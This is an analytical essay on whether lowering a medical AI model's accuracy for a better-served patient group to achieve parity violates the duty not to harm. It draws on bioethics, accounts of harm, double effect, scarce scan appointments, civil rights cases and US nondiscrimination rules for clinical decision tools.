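Mittelstadt and colleagues give four reasons for rejecting levelling down as a default. It needlessly harms the better-served group where performance is valuable in itself, as in medicine. It shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, weakens solidarity and adds to stigma. It misses a chance to serve the purpose of equality law, which is to reduce long-standing inequalities. It also conflicts with many theories of distributive justice, including the priority view, sufficiency and pluralist forms of egalitarianism.

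The appeal to harm depends on how closely accuracy is linked to patients' health, and that link is usually close in cancer screening and looser elsewhere. The complaint about wasted chances holds only if levelling down replaces efforts to improve the model, but a clinic could in principle do both. The claim about theories of justice is the easiest to check, because *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2025) works through a single case under each of the main theories.

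In Muralidharan and colleagues' example, trained graders examine patients for diabetic retinopathy serious enough to need a specialist, and they detect 90% of cases. An algorithm detects 97% in members of an ethnic group, M, and 100% in everyone else. Detection improves for both groups, but there is now a three-point gap between them where there was none. Muralidharan and colleagues then lower the figure for M to 89%, just below the graders' rate.

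| Theory | Verdict at 97% and 100% | Verdict at 89% and 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Strong egalitarianism (any inequality is wrong overall) | Wrong to use | Wrong to use |
| Moderate egalitarianism (inequality always counts against an act) | Wrong in one way, though perhaps right overall; developers must keep improving it | Unjust |
| Priority view | Justifiable, since the worst-off gain; perhaps a duty to improve it for M | Unjust |
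| Sufficiency | No injustice, since 97% is plausibly enough | Care for M falls below an acceptable standard |
| Classical liberalism (markets with a safety net) | No injustice | Care for M falls below a decent minimum |
| Libertarianism (only force, theft or deception makes a distribution unjust) | No injustice | Doctors deceive patients who expect the usual standard |
| Utilitarianism | No objection, since it finds more disease in both groups | Worse than using the algorithm only for non-members |

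If the algorithm catches 97% of cases in M, only strong egalitarianism forbids using it. A hospital that followed this view could return to the graders, who would miss seven more cases per hundred in M and ten more per hundred among everyone else. Or it could degrade the algorithm to 97% for all patients and miss three more cases per hundred outside M. Moderate egalitarians see a reason to level down but can say that the lost diagnoses outweigh it.

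If the algorithm's sensitivity for M is 89%, every theory implies that using it on everyone is wrong, but the theories disagree about what to do instead. Utilitarians would use the algorithm for non-members and graders for M, which finds 100% of cases among non-members and 90% in M. Strong egalitarians would reject that too, because it leaves a ten-point gap. It is also hard in practice to tell 89% from 91%. If researchers tested the algorithm on 300 members of M with the disease, the margin of error for its sensitivity would be about three and a half points either way.

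Muralidharan and colleagues use the case to argue about when an algorithm may be called biased. In a law, a guideline or a campaign, calling an algorithm biased amounts to demanding that someone fix it or stop using it. They hold that such demands are legitimate only if nobody could reasonably disagree with them. On their account, one may call an algorithm biased against a group only if it is less accurate for that group, its use is unjust even by the most permissive reasonable theory, and the injustice clearly arises because its users are shirking their responsibilities. The tool does not meet these conditions at 89% but does at 97%.

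A variant of the case shows why Muralidharan and colleagues include responsibility. Members of M make up at least 20% of people with diabetes but only 7.3% of those referred to specialists, because discrimination has pushed many into insecure work and they can't afford time off for screening. The algorithm would lower their share to 7.1%, even though it would refer more of them. If graders had correctly referred 1,000 patients, 73 of them from M, the algorithm would refer about 79 from M and 1,030 others. Levelling down to 97% for everyone would restore M's share to 7.3%, but it would miss about 31 people with the disease and add no referrals from M. They argue that one can reasonably deny that a diagnostic tool, or the clinician using it, is responsible for correcting unequal attendance at screening.

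Their standard is open to dispute because it lets people demand only what the least demanding reasonable theory requires. Egalitarians may object that this leaves real injustices unrecognised. The standard also applies only to demands made on other people. Muralidharan and colleagues say that a chief executive who decides that the company's own algorithm is too biased to release imposes nothing on anyone. Their argument therefore counts against a regulator who would require equal sensitivity whatever the consequences, but it does not settle whether a hospital that levels down its own model wrongs the patients whose disease the model then misses.

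## When does lowering a group's accuracy break the duty not to harm?

If a hospital lowers an AI system's accuracy for one group and a patient in that group has a cancer missed as a result, the patient can claim that the hospital harmed them without appealing to a theory of equality. Whether they are right depends on what the duty not to harm covers and what we compare their care with.

### The duty in medical ethics

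Doctors have long quoted the maxim *primum non nocere*, "above all, do no harm". Thomas Percival, the British physician who wrote the first developed modern account of medical ethics, ranked this duty above a patient's right to the truth. The best-known modern version is in Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979, which proposed four principles: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice.

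In the opening chapter of Ashcroft, Dawson and colleagues' *Principles of Health Care Ethics* (2007), Beauchamp defines non-maleficence as the requirement not to harm others. Beneficence covers preventing harm, providing benefits, and balancing benefits against risks and costs. Beauchamp and Childress break non-maleficence down into rules against killing, causing pain or suffering, incapacitating, causing offence, and depriving others of the goods of life. A missed cancer can lead to most of these harms.

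A hospital has less freedom under non-maleficence than under beneficence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, rules of non-maleficence are prohibitions that people must follow impartially and that can justify laws. Rules of beneficence require positive action, allow some partiality, and rarely justify punishing people who fail to follow them. The philosopher Bernard Gert held that people have no general duty of beneficence, but he accepted that doctors and other professionals have duties to help because of their roles.

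Neither principle always takes priority. The University of Washington's *Principles of Bioethics* describes the principles as "powerful action guides" and not absolutes. In *beneficência*, Beauchamp explains why he and Childress reject any fixed ranking, though some writers think the duty not to injure is always stronger than the duty to help. A nurse who takes blood from a donor causes a small harm with the needle, but saving someone's life with the blood clearly justifies it.

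The duty also covers risk. Throwing a rock on a crowded beach is wrong even if it hits nobody. In *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints*, DeGrazia and Millum forbid only *excessive* risk, because almost everything people do puts someone at some risk. Opening a storm door, for example, might hit a toddler behind it. They judge whether a risk is excessive by how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and whether the circumstances justify taking it.

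*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* claims without qualification that sacrificing performance for fairness violates non-maleficence, and cites Beauchamp and Childress in support. But Beauchamp says that nobody can straightforwardly deduce practical judgements from such principles.

Some writers on AI ethics use "non-maleficence" to mean nearly the opposite of what it means in medicine. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) describes a "non-maleficence principle", taken from the philosopher Derek Leben, under which the fairest outcome spreads harms equally, though benefits may be unequal. The trained model in the invented clinic misses 10 cancers in group A and 20 in group B. Pure levelling down makes it miss 20 in each, which satisfies Leben's principle but, in the medical sense, may harm the ten additional people in group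 A whose cancers are missed.

### What counts as harming a patient

DeGrazia and Millum compare three accounts of harm, and each treats a missed cancer differently.

On a historical account, you harm someone if you leave them worse off than they were before you acted. A patient with an undetected tumour already had it when they came for screening, so this account makes it hard to say that the screening harmed them. On a non-comparative account, you harm someone if you cause a bad state such as pain or early death, whatever would have happened otherwise. That seems to fit a patient who dies of a missed cancer, but it leaves open whether the clinic or the tumour caused the death. DeGrazia and Millum also object that being dead is not a state anybody is in, so this account can't explain why death harms the person who dies.

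They prefer a counterfactual account, on which an intervention harms a person when that person would have fared better without it. In their example, a pharmacist carelessly gives a sick child only part of the prescribed dose. The child improves, but less than she would have on the full dose, so the mistake harmed her. The levelled-down model resembles the partial dose, since group A still does better than it would with no model.

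The counterfactual account also limits the number of people harmed by levelling down. DeGrazia and Millum accept that an aneurysm does not harm a man if it kills him one second before a firing squad would have shot him. In the same way, a missed flag does no harm if a radiologist finds the tumour anyway, if the patient would not have reached treatment in time, or if the tumour would never have grown. If only 70% of flagged patients in group A start treatment in time, lowering the group's sensitivity from 90% to 80% harms about seven people rather than ten for every 100 patients with tumours.

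The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm more narrowly. In *Harm to Others* (1984), which examines when the law may restrict people's freedom, he counted something as a harm only if it both sets back a person's interests and wrongs them. Losing a fair race sets back the loser's interests but is not a harm in this sense. Beauchamp and Childress borrow the idea of a setback to interests but do not require a wrong, so on their account a harm can be justified.

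Feinberg's account requires a critic to show that patients have a right to the accuracy they lost before saying that levelling down harms them. Beauchamp and Childress's account allows the critic to call the loss a harm immediately, but the critic must then show that nothing justifies it. Under both accounts, the critic must answer whether patients lost something and whether the clinic was entitled to take it away. The accounts differ in when the critic can use the word "harm", so two people can disagree about whether levelling down is harmful while agreeing about everything the clinic did.

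### Three baselines for one clinic

The counterfactual account requires a baseline, which depends on what counts as the intervention. In the pharmacist's case, if the intervention is supplying the medicine, the child would otherwise have had none, so the partial dose helped her. If the intervention is the mistake, she would otherwise have had the full dose, so the partial dose harmed her. DeGrazia and Millum treat the mistake as the intervention, which is natural because a doctor had prescribed the full dose and the pharmacist's job was to supply it.

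The clinic's case is harder because nobody prescribed a sensitivity. Three baselines are plausible:

- The model as trained, which finds 90 cancers in group A and 80 in group B. This is also the kind of baseline that the no-harm criterion uses when it compares each group's error with an ordinary model's.
- Care without the model, which finds 75 in each group.
- The standard of care that the clinic owes its patients, which may be higher or lower than either.

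| Alternative | Cancers found, A/B | Against the model as trained | Against care without the model | Against the standard of care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 90/80 | No change | A gains 15, B gains 5 | Harms B if the standard is above 80, and A too if it is above 90 |
| Mixed change | 85/85 | Harms A (5 fewer); B gains 5 | Both gain 10 | Harms both if the standard is above 85 |
| Linked trade | 85/85 | Harms A (5 fewer); B gains 5 | Both gain 10 | Harms both if the standard is above 85 |
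| Pure levelling down | 80/80 | Harms A (10 fewer) | Both gain 5 | Harms both if the standard is above 80 |
| Joint loss | 78/78 | Harms A (12 fewer) and B (2 fewer) | Both gain 3 | Harms both if the standard is above 78 |
| Withholding the model | 75/75 | Harms A (15 fewer) and B (5 fewer) | No change | Harms both if the standard is above 75 |
| Levelling up | 90/90 | B gains 10 | Both gain 15 | Harms both if the standard is above 90 |

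So pure levelling down harms group A compared with the trained model and harms nobody compared with unaided clinicians. It harms nobody compared with the standard of care if that standard is 80 or lower, but it harms both groups if the standard is higher.

The trained model can count as already harming group B only if we measure harm against the standard of care. Suppose the clinic owes every patient a test that finds 85 of every 100 cancers, but the trained model finds only 80 in group B. Pure levelling down leaves group B at 80 and lowers group A to 80, so both groups fall five short of the standard.

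The table counts only cancers found, which makes levelling up look better than it is. Levelling up also sends 300 more healthy people in group B for scans, which leave most of them slightly worse off. *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* warns that teams who adjust thresholds this way must understand the clinical consequences of referring too many people. The clinic can justify the scans the way surgeons justify an incision, by the expected benefit to the person who undergoes it. Each of the 310 extra people flagged has a one-in-31 chance of having a cancer that the scan finds, and the clinic has judged that chance worth the trouble to that person.

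### Models in use and models still being built

For a model already in use, the trained model is the right baseline. Suppose the clinic raises group A's threshold and changes nothing else. A patient in group A whose score would have led to a scan the day before now goes home reassured. The change of threshold is the intervention, and without it the patient would have been scanned. Care from unaided clinicians is the wrong comparison, because the clinic was already using the model.

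Patients in this position also lose protection that they and their doctors may be relying on. A radiologist who has worked with the model for a year may have learned that it rarely misses a tumour in group A and may look less carefully at the scans it clears.

Before release, the trained model is a less reliable baseline. Training the same network twice gives slightly different results, so there may be no single accuracy that group A would otherwise have had. NH-Fair trained many ordinary models and had to pick one for comparison. If a developer's ordinary models find between 87 and 92 cancers in group A, nobody in the group can complain that they didn't get the one that happened to find 92.

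Comparing the release with what the hospital would otherwise have done is a worse test of harm, because the result depends on the hospital's intentions. If the hospital would have released the 90/80 model, then releasing the 80/80 model harms group A. If its board had already resolved never to use an unequal model, the alternative was no model, and the same 80/80 release benefits everyone. A hospital could then make any amount of levelling down count as harmless by passing a resolution first. But the resolution doesn't excuse the hospital, just as the pharmacist isn't excused by having decided beforehand to supply a partial dose or nothing.

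The standard of care is therefore the better baseline for a model still being built, since it doesn't change with the hospital's plans. But people disagree about what sets it. If it is whatever most clinics do, the first clinic to adopt a model only has to find the 75 cancers that unaided clinicians find. The standard then rises as other clinics adopt the model, so an 80/80 release that harmed nobody in the first year could fall short in the fifth.

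Alternatively, the standard could be what a careful professional would provide with the means available. American courts have sometimes taken this view. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State held two ophthalmologists liable for not giving a cheap, harmless glaucoma test to a patient in her early thirties, although eye doctors did not routinely test people under 40. By that reasoning, a developer who has a 90/80 model ready and ships an 80/80 one has to justify the lower accuracy for group A, whatever other clinics do, but a developer who never got above 80 for that group with reasonable effort and data does not.

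The standard of care is too lenient a test of harm for a model already in use. If the standard is 85, the clinic could cut group A from 90 to 85 for no reason and harm nobody by that measure, even though five more people would go home with undetected cancers.

### Degrading a model and failing to improve it

In the hypothetical clinic, raising group A's threshold leaves ten people with cancers that the clinic could have found. Declining to lower group B's threshold when there are spare appointments also leaves ten. Most people would judge the first choice more harshly, because it worsens group A's care, while the second only fails to improve group B's.

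DeGrazia and Millum have a case that helps to sort these out. You buy a drum for Manuel, then decide to keep it, and he never finds out. He is worse off than if you had given it to him, but it seems wrong to say that you harmed him. They conclude that people are responsible for a harm only if they cause it or have an ethical duty to prevent it. You had no duty to give Manuel a drum, but the pharmacist had a duty to supply the medicine.

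Doctors have a duty to look for cancer in the people they screen, so a clinic can't excuse an avoidable shortfall in accuracy for group B just by saying that it did nothing. How far that duty extends depends on why the shortfall exists. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, distinguish two causes. A model may do worse for a group than it could have, for instance because the training data included few of its members, or the task may be harder for that group. Breast tissue hides part of the chest on a frontal X-ray, which may explain why one study found that models recognised some diseases less well in women even after training on women alone.

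If developers neglected to collect data on group B, they helped cause its missed cancers. But if group B's scans carry less information, nobody caused the difference, and whoever lowers the other group's accuracy to match causes an additional loss.

A defender of the clinic can reply that raising a threshold isn't doing something to anyone, because the clinic just stops offering scans that it used to offer. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argued in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawal of Aid* (1993) that someone who withdraws their own continuing help usually lets the other person die, while someone who removes protection that another person provided usually kills. On this view, a clinic that raises the threshold on its own model is closer to allowing harm than to inflicting it, but a software company that changes a hospital's threshold without asking is closer to inflicting it.

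The reply shows that levelling down is unlike poisoning a patient, but it doesn't show that the clinic has kept its duty not to harm. A doctor who turned off a patient's ventilator because patients elsewhere had none would also be withdrawing the hospital's own help, and nobody would excuse the doctor on that ground. Medical ethicists accept that doctors may stop a treatment that a patient has validly refused, but Group A hasn't refused anything.

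### Is the loss a means or a side effect?

Many ethicists think it matters whether someone intends a harm or only foresees it. The doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic moral theology, permits an act with both a good and a bad effect under four conditions. The act must not be wrong in itself, the person must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good must be important enough to justify the bad. The usual example is a doctor who gives a dying patient enough morphine to relieve severe pain, knowing that it may shorten the patient's life.

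The linked trade meets the condition about means because the missed cancers in group A do not produce the gain for group B. The clinic moves scan appointments from group A to group B because group B needs them. If the five people in group A whose cancers it now misses were all diagnosed elsewhere, group B would still have its appointments and its five extra diagnoses.

Pure levelling down closes the accuracy gap between groups only by making the model worse for the better-served group. If the gap closes only because ten people with cancer in group A go unflagged, flagging them would reopen it. A clinic therefore can't describe their missed diagnoses as an unfortunate by-product of equality, because they are what closed the gap.

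The clinic might reply that it intends only for the model not to flag these people, and would be glad if a nurse found their tumours some other way. Philosophers have argued for decades about how close an effect must be to what someone intends before it counts as intended too. But here the reply undermines the clinic's reason for levelling down. If the clinic wants the two groups of patients to have equal chances of diagnosis, the nurse's discoveries would make those chances unequal again, so it does need these people to go undiagnosed. If it only wants the model to be equally sensitive for both groups, it can welcome the discoveries, but then it has reduced people's care to equalise a statistic that may not reflect how patients fare.

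A developer who sets a fairness penalty never decides to lower group A's results, which makes the problem subtler. Training shrinks the gap between the groups in whatever way adds least to the model's overall error. Losing a point in A reduces the penalty exactly as much as gaining a point in B, so A's loss is still a means of narrowing the gap, and developers who know the published experiments can foresee it. In joint loss, group B's two extra missed cancers widen the gap, so they aren't a means to anything, but they fail the condition that the good must justify the bad.

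The linked trade passes the test about means but may still be unjustified, because five diagnoses gained don't obviously justify five lost. *Outline of the Dual Value Theory*, another chapter of DeGrazia and Millum's book, holds that a greater benefit to others is not enough to justify harming people who have rights, and here the benefit isn't greater than the harm. But group A's patients may not have had a right to those appointments. DeGrazia and Millum describe a student, Al, who would have been top of a calculus class and earned a glowing reference if Jill hadn't outperformed him. They accept that Jill harmed Al, but hold that she did nothing even presumptively wrong.

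Scarce appointments are similar if the clinic gives them to the people most likely to have cancer. In the invented programme, the model's scores for group B were often too low, so some people in group B lost appointments to lower-risk people in group A. Correcting the scores makes some members of group A worse off but doesn't wrong them, because, like Al, they had no claim to come first.

Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, draw a related distinction between using prediction for polar and non-polar decisions. In polar decisions, such as who gets a scarce place on a programme, nearly everyone wants the same answer, and patients compete for it. In non-polar decisions, doctors weigh the benefits and harms of a procedure for one patient, who may be better off without it. Scanning is a non-polar decision when the clinic has spare appointments, because nobody else needs the appointment.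 The only question is then whether the scan is good for this patient, and moving the threshold to match another group's results gives this patient a worse answer.

### Harm to nobody in particular

No one can say in advance which ten people in group A will go undiagnosed. If the clinic screens 10,000 people in the group, each has an additional 1 in 1,000 chance of having a cancer missed that the old threshold would have caught. Some might think the risk is too small and the victims too anonymous for this to count as harming anyone.

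The chance of harm is small only when averaged over the whole group. Suppose group A has 10,000 people, and 100 of them have scores between the old threshold and the new one. If ten of those 100 have cancer, each of the 100 loses a scan that had a one-in-ten chance of finding a cancer, and the other 9,900 lose nothing. If the clinic has already scored them, it could identify the 100 by name. The 90 without cancer avoid a needless scan, but the clinic already took that into account when it set the original threshold.

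Under DeGrazia and Millum's test, a risk that is tolerable in one setting may be excessive in another. A local anaesthetic has a tiny chance of causing a fatal allergic reaction, and doctors accept it because the injection spares the same patient pain. The people between the two thresholds face a much larger risk than that, and their only benefit is avoiding a scan that the clinic thought worth having. Group B gains nothing, so only equality could justify the risk in this example.

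The anonymity also doesn't last. A hospital that keeps its scores can later check which patients with cancer scored between the old and new thresholds to find those the old setting would have flagged. If it replaced the model instead of moving the threshold, it can run the old model on the stored scans. Lawyers usually struggle to prove what would have happened without a medical mistake, but after levelling down the evidence is unusually clear.

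### What developers, hospitals and clinicians owe

Responsibility usually depends on how much control someone had and what they could foresee, as *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) explains, and people can also be at fault for not knowing what they should have known. When a levelled-down model misses a cancer, the developer, the hospital and the clinician differ in how much control they had and what they could foresee.

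Developers choose the fairness constraint and can see what each group loses under it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* holds designers responsible if they fail to make clear which values a system seeks to maximise, or how far users can trust it for particular groups. A developer who accepts ten more missed diagnoses to achieve parity and reports only that the model "meets equal opportunity" makes neither clear. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* argues that developers should decide which disparities to correct, and can leave minor ones alone even when they are statistically significant, because they are unlikely to put patients at any real disadvantage.

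The trained model finds five more cancers in group B than unaided care does. Developers and hospitals may still feel that releasing an unequal model would be harmful, but any wrong to group B must consist in giving it less than it is owed or in adding to an unjust pattern. Muralidharan and colleagues dispute the assumption that every act which contributes to an unjust outcome is wrong. They point out that on some accounts of structural injustice, most of the individual acts that together produce an injustice are blameless. A developer who accepts the assumption can still question whether levelling down helps group B, since 80 of its cancers are found either way.

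Hospitals have a duty of care to particular patients, which a developer may not have. They also know things a developer often doesn't, such as how many scan appointments they have, and so whether a loss in one group would help another. A hospital should compare each group's results before and after an update, and refuse the update if a loss in one group helps nobody.

If a regulator banned models with unequal sensitivity and the hospital couldn't raise group B's, the hospital could choose only between 80/80 and 75/75. Levelling down to 80/80 would then be its best option for both groups, and the complaint about the ten lost diagnoses would be against the regulator. The hospital would still have to show that it had tried to raise group B's results first.

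Clinicians usually don't know that a model has been levelled down, so they can't make up for the lost accuracy. If they do know, their duty to the patient in front of them is the hardest to reconcile with parity. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* holds doctors blameworthy if they fail to tell patients about an AI tool's risks, benefits and alternatives. For someone in group A with a score just below the new threshold, the alternative is a scan that the clinic would have offered them until recently and still has room for. A clinician who mentions it will probably order it. If every clinician did this, the groups would be unequal again, so the policy can work only if clinicians stay uninformed or keep quiet.

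The same article lists four possible responses to unjust differences in performance: correct the training data, tell each group how well the tool works for them and let them choose, exclude groups for whom it works badly, or use it anyway if everyone benefits enough. The article doesn't claim the list is complete, but none of the four makes the tool worse for the people it already serves well.

### Plain violation, or no claim at all?

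Some people think that deliberately degrading a medical model plainly violates non-maleficence. Suppose a doctor has two blood tests that cost the same, and one finds 90 of every 100 cancers while the other finds 80. The doctor uses the weaker test on a patient because patients elsewhere can get only that one. The patient never agreed to this, and the patients elsewhere are no better off. If the doctor does wrong, a developer who does the same to 10,000 people seems to do wrong too. Mittelstadt and colleagues observe that people who bring claims under equality law typically ask for a share in the benefit that others already have, not for levelling down.

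This argument is right that there is a harm, at least when the model is in use and the lost flags would have led to treatment. But that harm isn't necessarily a violation, because non-maleficence forbids only unjustified harm, and people who level models down think that equality, or something equality brings about, justifies it. They may be wrong, but someone has to show that. The argument also doesn't cover some cases that people call levelling down, such as a linked trade, where the stronger test would go to someone else, or a model under development for which nobody yet has a 90% version to give up.

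Other people deny that anyone has a claim to a particular model's accuracy. Hospitals buy cheaper scanners, change suppliers and tighten referral rules, and some diseases go undetected as a result. Few people would say that a hospital violates non-maleficence whenever it buys the second-best machine. DeGrazia and Millum's own rule against depriving people of goods and opportunities applies only to things to which they have "legitimate claims". On this view, the child had a claim to a full dose because a doctor prescribed it, but nothing similar gives group A a claim to a sensitivity of 90%. Levelling down may therefore be a poor way to help patients, or unjust, but it doesn't harm them in the sense relevant to non-maleficence.

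The comparison with cheaper scanners is weaker than it looks, because a hospital that saves money on a scanner can spend it on other patients, which makes the purchase a kind of linked trade. In pure levelling down, the clinic saves some scans, but it already had appointments to spare. If it used the savings for someone else, it would no longer be levelling down. The argument also implies, implausibly, that if patients have no claim to accuracy above the standard of care, the clinic could lower group A's results out of spite or boredom without harming anyone. Even if patients have no claim to 90%, they can have a claim against losing part of their care for reasons unrelated to anyone's care.

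Treating levelling down as a breach of a different principle would not help the clinic much. If justice means equal results, 80/80 is just and group A has no complaint on that ground. Beneficence is more demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an influential test for when people are obliged to help. Someone must be at risk of losing something basic, your action must be necessary to prevent the loss and likely to do so, and helping must not put you at significant risk or cost, or burden you more than it benefits them. People in group A are at risk of losing their lives, and the clinic could find ten more of their cancers just by leaving the threshold where it was. It has the appointments to do so. Even if levelling down is only a failure to help, the clinic was obliged to give that help.

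## Can any benefit of fairness justify the loss?

Someone who lowers one group's accuracy can try to justify the harm by pointing to benefits for other patients, now or later, without claiming that equality is valuable in itself. Those benefits have to be real, and large enough to set against missed diagnoses.

### When scan appointments are scarce

The best justification is a linked trade, in which one group's loss makes the other's gain possible. Suppose the invented clinic has no spare appointments and moves existing ones from group A to group B in blocks of 75. It takes each block from the lowest-risk people in A who are due for a scan and gives it to the highest-risk people in B who would otherwise miss out. With each block, the clinic misses more cancers in A and finds fewer new ones in B than it did with the block before.

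| Appointments moved from A to B | Cancers found, A/B | Total | Total if a cancer found in B counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90/80 | 170 | 250 |
| 75 | 88/83 | 171 | 254 |
| 150 | 85/85 | 170 | 255 |
| 225 | 81/86 | 167 | 253 |

A utilitarian who values every detected cancer equally would move 75 appointments and stop, because moving the next block would detect two more cancers in B but miss three more in A. Scarcity therefore gives a utilitarian a reason to narrow the gap, but in this example no reason to close it completely.

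If patients in B are poorer and less healthy, and a prioritarian counts each cancer found there double, the prioritarian's best choice is to move 150 appointments. That makes the groups equal, but only by coincidence. If a cancer found in B counted 1.2 times as much, the prioritarian would stop at 75. If patients in A had the worse lives and cancers found there counted double, the prioritarian would move none, even though the model serves B worse.

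Someone who reads non-maleficence strictly, so that no benefit to others can justify a harm, may object even to the first block, because two people in A lose a diagnosis. The objection depends on whether those people had a claim to the appointments. If the clinic's rule is to scan the people at highest risk, the first 75 people in A had no such claim, because only two of them have cancer, compared with three of the people who replace them. The second block would instead take appointments from people at higher risk and give them to people at lower risk. On this version of the strict view, the clinic may go to 88/83 and no further, which is also where the utilitarian stops.

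Mittelstadt and colleagues accept a similar argument outside medicine. Many American universities spend far more on prestigious men's sports than on women's and can't afford to raise every team to that level, so fairness requires taking something from the men's teams. They think the argument usually fails for goods that one person can have without leaving less for others, such as accuracy in cancer screening. Reading one patient's scan correctly doesn't make anyone else's reading less accurate, but appointments for scans are scarce. A clinic can therefore use the argument to justify moving appointments between groups, but not to justify making the model's predictions worse.

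The hospital also has to check that patients in group B get the appointments. Fairness software usually has no information about "how big the pie is", as Mittelstadt and colleagues put it, so it will lower group A's sensitivity whether or not anyone in B gets a scan. The shortage may also be temporary. If the hospital can pay for 150 more appointments, it can find 90 cancers in A and 85 in B, and then nothing justifies lowering A's sensitivity.

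### Insult and trust

If patients in group B learn that the hospital keeps using a model it knows misses more of their cancers, they may conclude that the hospital cares less about them. They may be right to feel insulted even if the model finds more of their cancers than doctors working alone would. On this view, equal results matter because they show equal concern.

US law gives some support to separating the insult of unequal treatment from the material loss. In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), a case about Social Security benefits for spouses, the Supreme Court reasoned that unequal treatment can injure people by stigmatising them, regardless of any financial loss, so a government could remedy the injury by withdrawing the benefit from the favoured group.

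An insult can also have medical effects if it keeps people away. Suppose one in eight people in group B refuses screening because the tool is unequal, and all of them would return if it were equal. At 90/80, the clinic would then find only 70 of B's 100 cancers. Lowering A to 80 would bring B's patients back, and the clinic would find 80. Ten people in A would lose a diagnosis and ten in B would gain one, so the change would be a linked trade that works through trust. This is the most promising version of the argument because group B benefits.

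However, it works only if many people in B care more about equality as such than about how many of their own cancers the clinic finds, and if people in A keep coming after they learn that the hospital deliberately made their screening worse. If one in eight of the people in A stopped coming, the clinic would find only 70 cancers in A and the total would fall again.

Mittelstadt and colleagues reply that levelling down can itself stigmatise and divide people, and they draw on American civil rights cases. The best known is *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971; opinions published on Justia). In 1962, Jackson, Mississippi had four public swimming pools for white people and one for Black people. After a court declared segregation unconstitutional, the city opened its parks, golf courses and zoo to everyone. But it closed the four pools it owned and gave up its lease on the fifth, which the YMCA continued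 to run for white people only.

Black residents sued to make the city reopen the pools. The Supreme Court ruled for the city because it had closed them to "black and white alike" and had no duty to run pools. The majority also declined to treat the council's motives as a reason to strike down the closure. Justice Byron White, dissenting, thought the closure expressed an official view that Black people were unfit to associate with white people. Eisenberg (1986) notes in *Palmer v. Thompson* that the vote was 5–4 and that later decisions undermined the majority's claim that legislators' motives are irrelevant.

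The Jackson case shows that an equal loss doesn't prove equal respect, because people also look at why someone imposed it and what else could have been done. It doesn't show that levelling down a medical tool is always an insult, since a clinic usually has a much better motive than Jackson's council did and may sincerely want to treat its patients as equals. But the clinic would still have to tell group B that the model missed the same 20 cancers in their group as before, and that the clinic had responded by missing more in group A.

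Levelling down can also turn people against the group that complained. In *Cazares v. Barber*, another case that Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss, a student was kept out of the National Honor Society because of her pregnancy, marital status and living situation. She won her case, but the school district responded by cancelling the ceremony and leaving the programme, so she never became a member and her classmates lost their membership. Patients in group A whose screening got worse after complaints from group B could easily blame B.

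The insult is a good reason to tell patients about the gap and to try to close it by finding more cancers in B. It would justify levelling down only if a hospital had evidence that equality by itself brings enough people back for scans. The court cases don't provide that evidence, because they concern pools, schools and pensions rather than decisions about whether to go for a scan.

### Pressure on developers

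A third justification treats levelling down as a protest. When Benton County, Oregon, was sued to stop it issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples, it suspended all marriage licences until the courts settled the question. The legal scholar Deborah Brake, whom Mittelstadt and colleagues quote, defends the suspension because the county did it to support gay couples. The suspension was temporary, and gay residents understood that the county was on their side.

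Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly degrade a model for the better-served group, denying hospitals and companies a high-accuracy product until it also worked acceptably for everyone else. The pressure to improve the model would be greatest where the better-served group includes most of the customers, or the most powerful ones. They present this as a possible justification that depends on the circumstances, and don't endorse it in any particular case.

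Suppose developers would take four years to raise group B from 80 to 90 in the invented clinic if nobody pressured them. The clinic misses ten more cancers in A for each year of levelling down, and finds ten more in B for each year the protest cuts from the wait. If the better model arrives after three years, the clinic has missed 30 more cancers in A and found ten more in B. It breaks even if the model arrives after two years. In general, the protest has to more than halve the wait before the clinic finds more cancers than it misses.

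Patients in group A also have no say in the protest. A couple who wait for a marriage licence can usually still marry, but a patient whose cancer grows for a year may not recover. The pressure works only if someone notices it, and a fairness penalty applied during training produces a model that looks equal, which gives customers less reason to complain. A hospital can instead pressure a developer by holding back payment or publishing each group's results, so that the burden falls on the company rather than on people with cancer.

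### What happens when the law applies the pressure

Governments can also put pressure on hospitals and developers. Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule, § 92.210, extends the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI models and simple calculators. The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, forbids discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. Providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools.

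The rule doesn't require equal accuracy. According to *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, the Department of Health and Human Services declined to make providers strictly liable for using these tools, and it is unsettled how far the general ban covers accuracy gaps in tools that don't use a protected trait. A hospital therefore has no obvious legal reason to level a model down, though a cautious one might do so to avoid a complaint.

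The rule was still in force in October 2026, but federal enforcement has weakened. A 2025 executive order tells agencies to give low priority to cases about disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a group, whether or not anyone intended it. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new final rule that ends the use of disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI, the main federal ban on race discrimination by recipients of federal money. Section 1557's ban on race discrimination comes from Title VI, so the change may also weaken § 92.210, though how much is unclear. HHS still enforces Section 1557 in other settings. In September, HHS (2026) announced that it had found violations of Title VI and Section 1557 in admissions to Duke's medical school.

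The economic model in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, in which an equal-accuracy rule can harm the patients it is meant to protect, also covers liability under § 92.210. It makes these assumptions:

- Each patient needs one of two treatments. The doctor starts with an opinion about which, and the doctor's confidence varies from patient to patient.
- An AI firm earns a fee each time a doctor uses its tool. Raising accuracy costs the firm more for the disadvantaged group than for the advantaged group.
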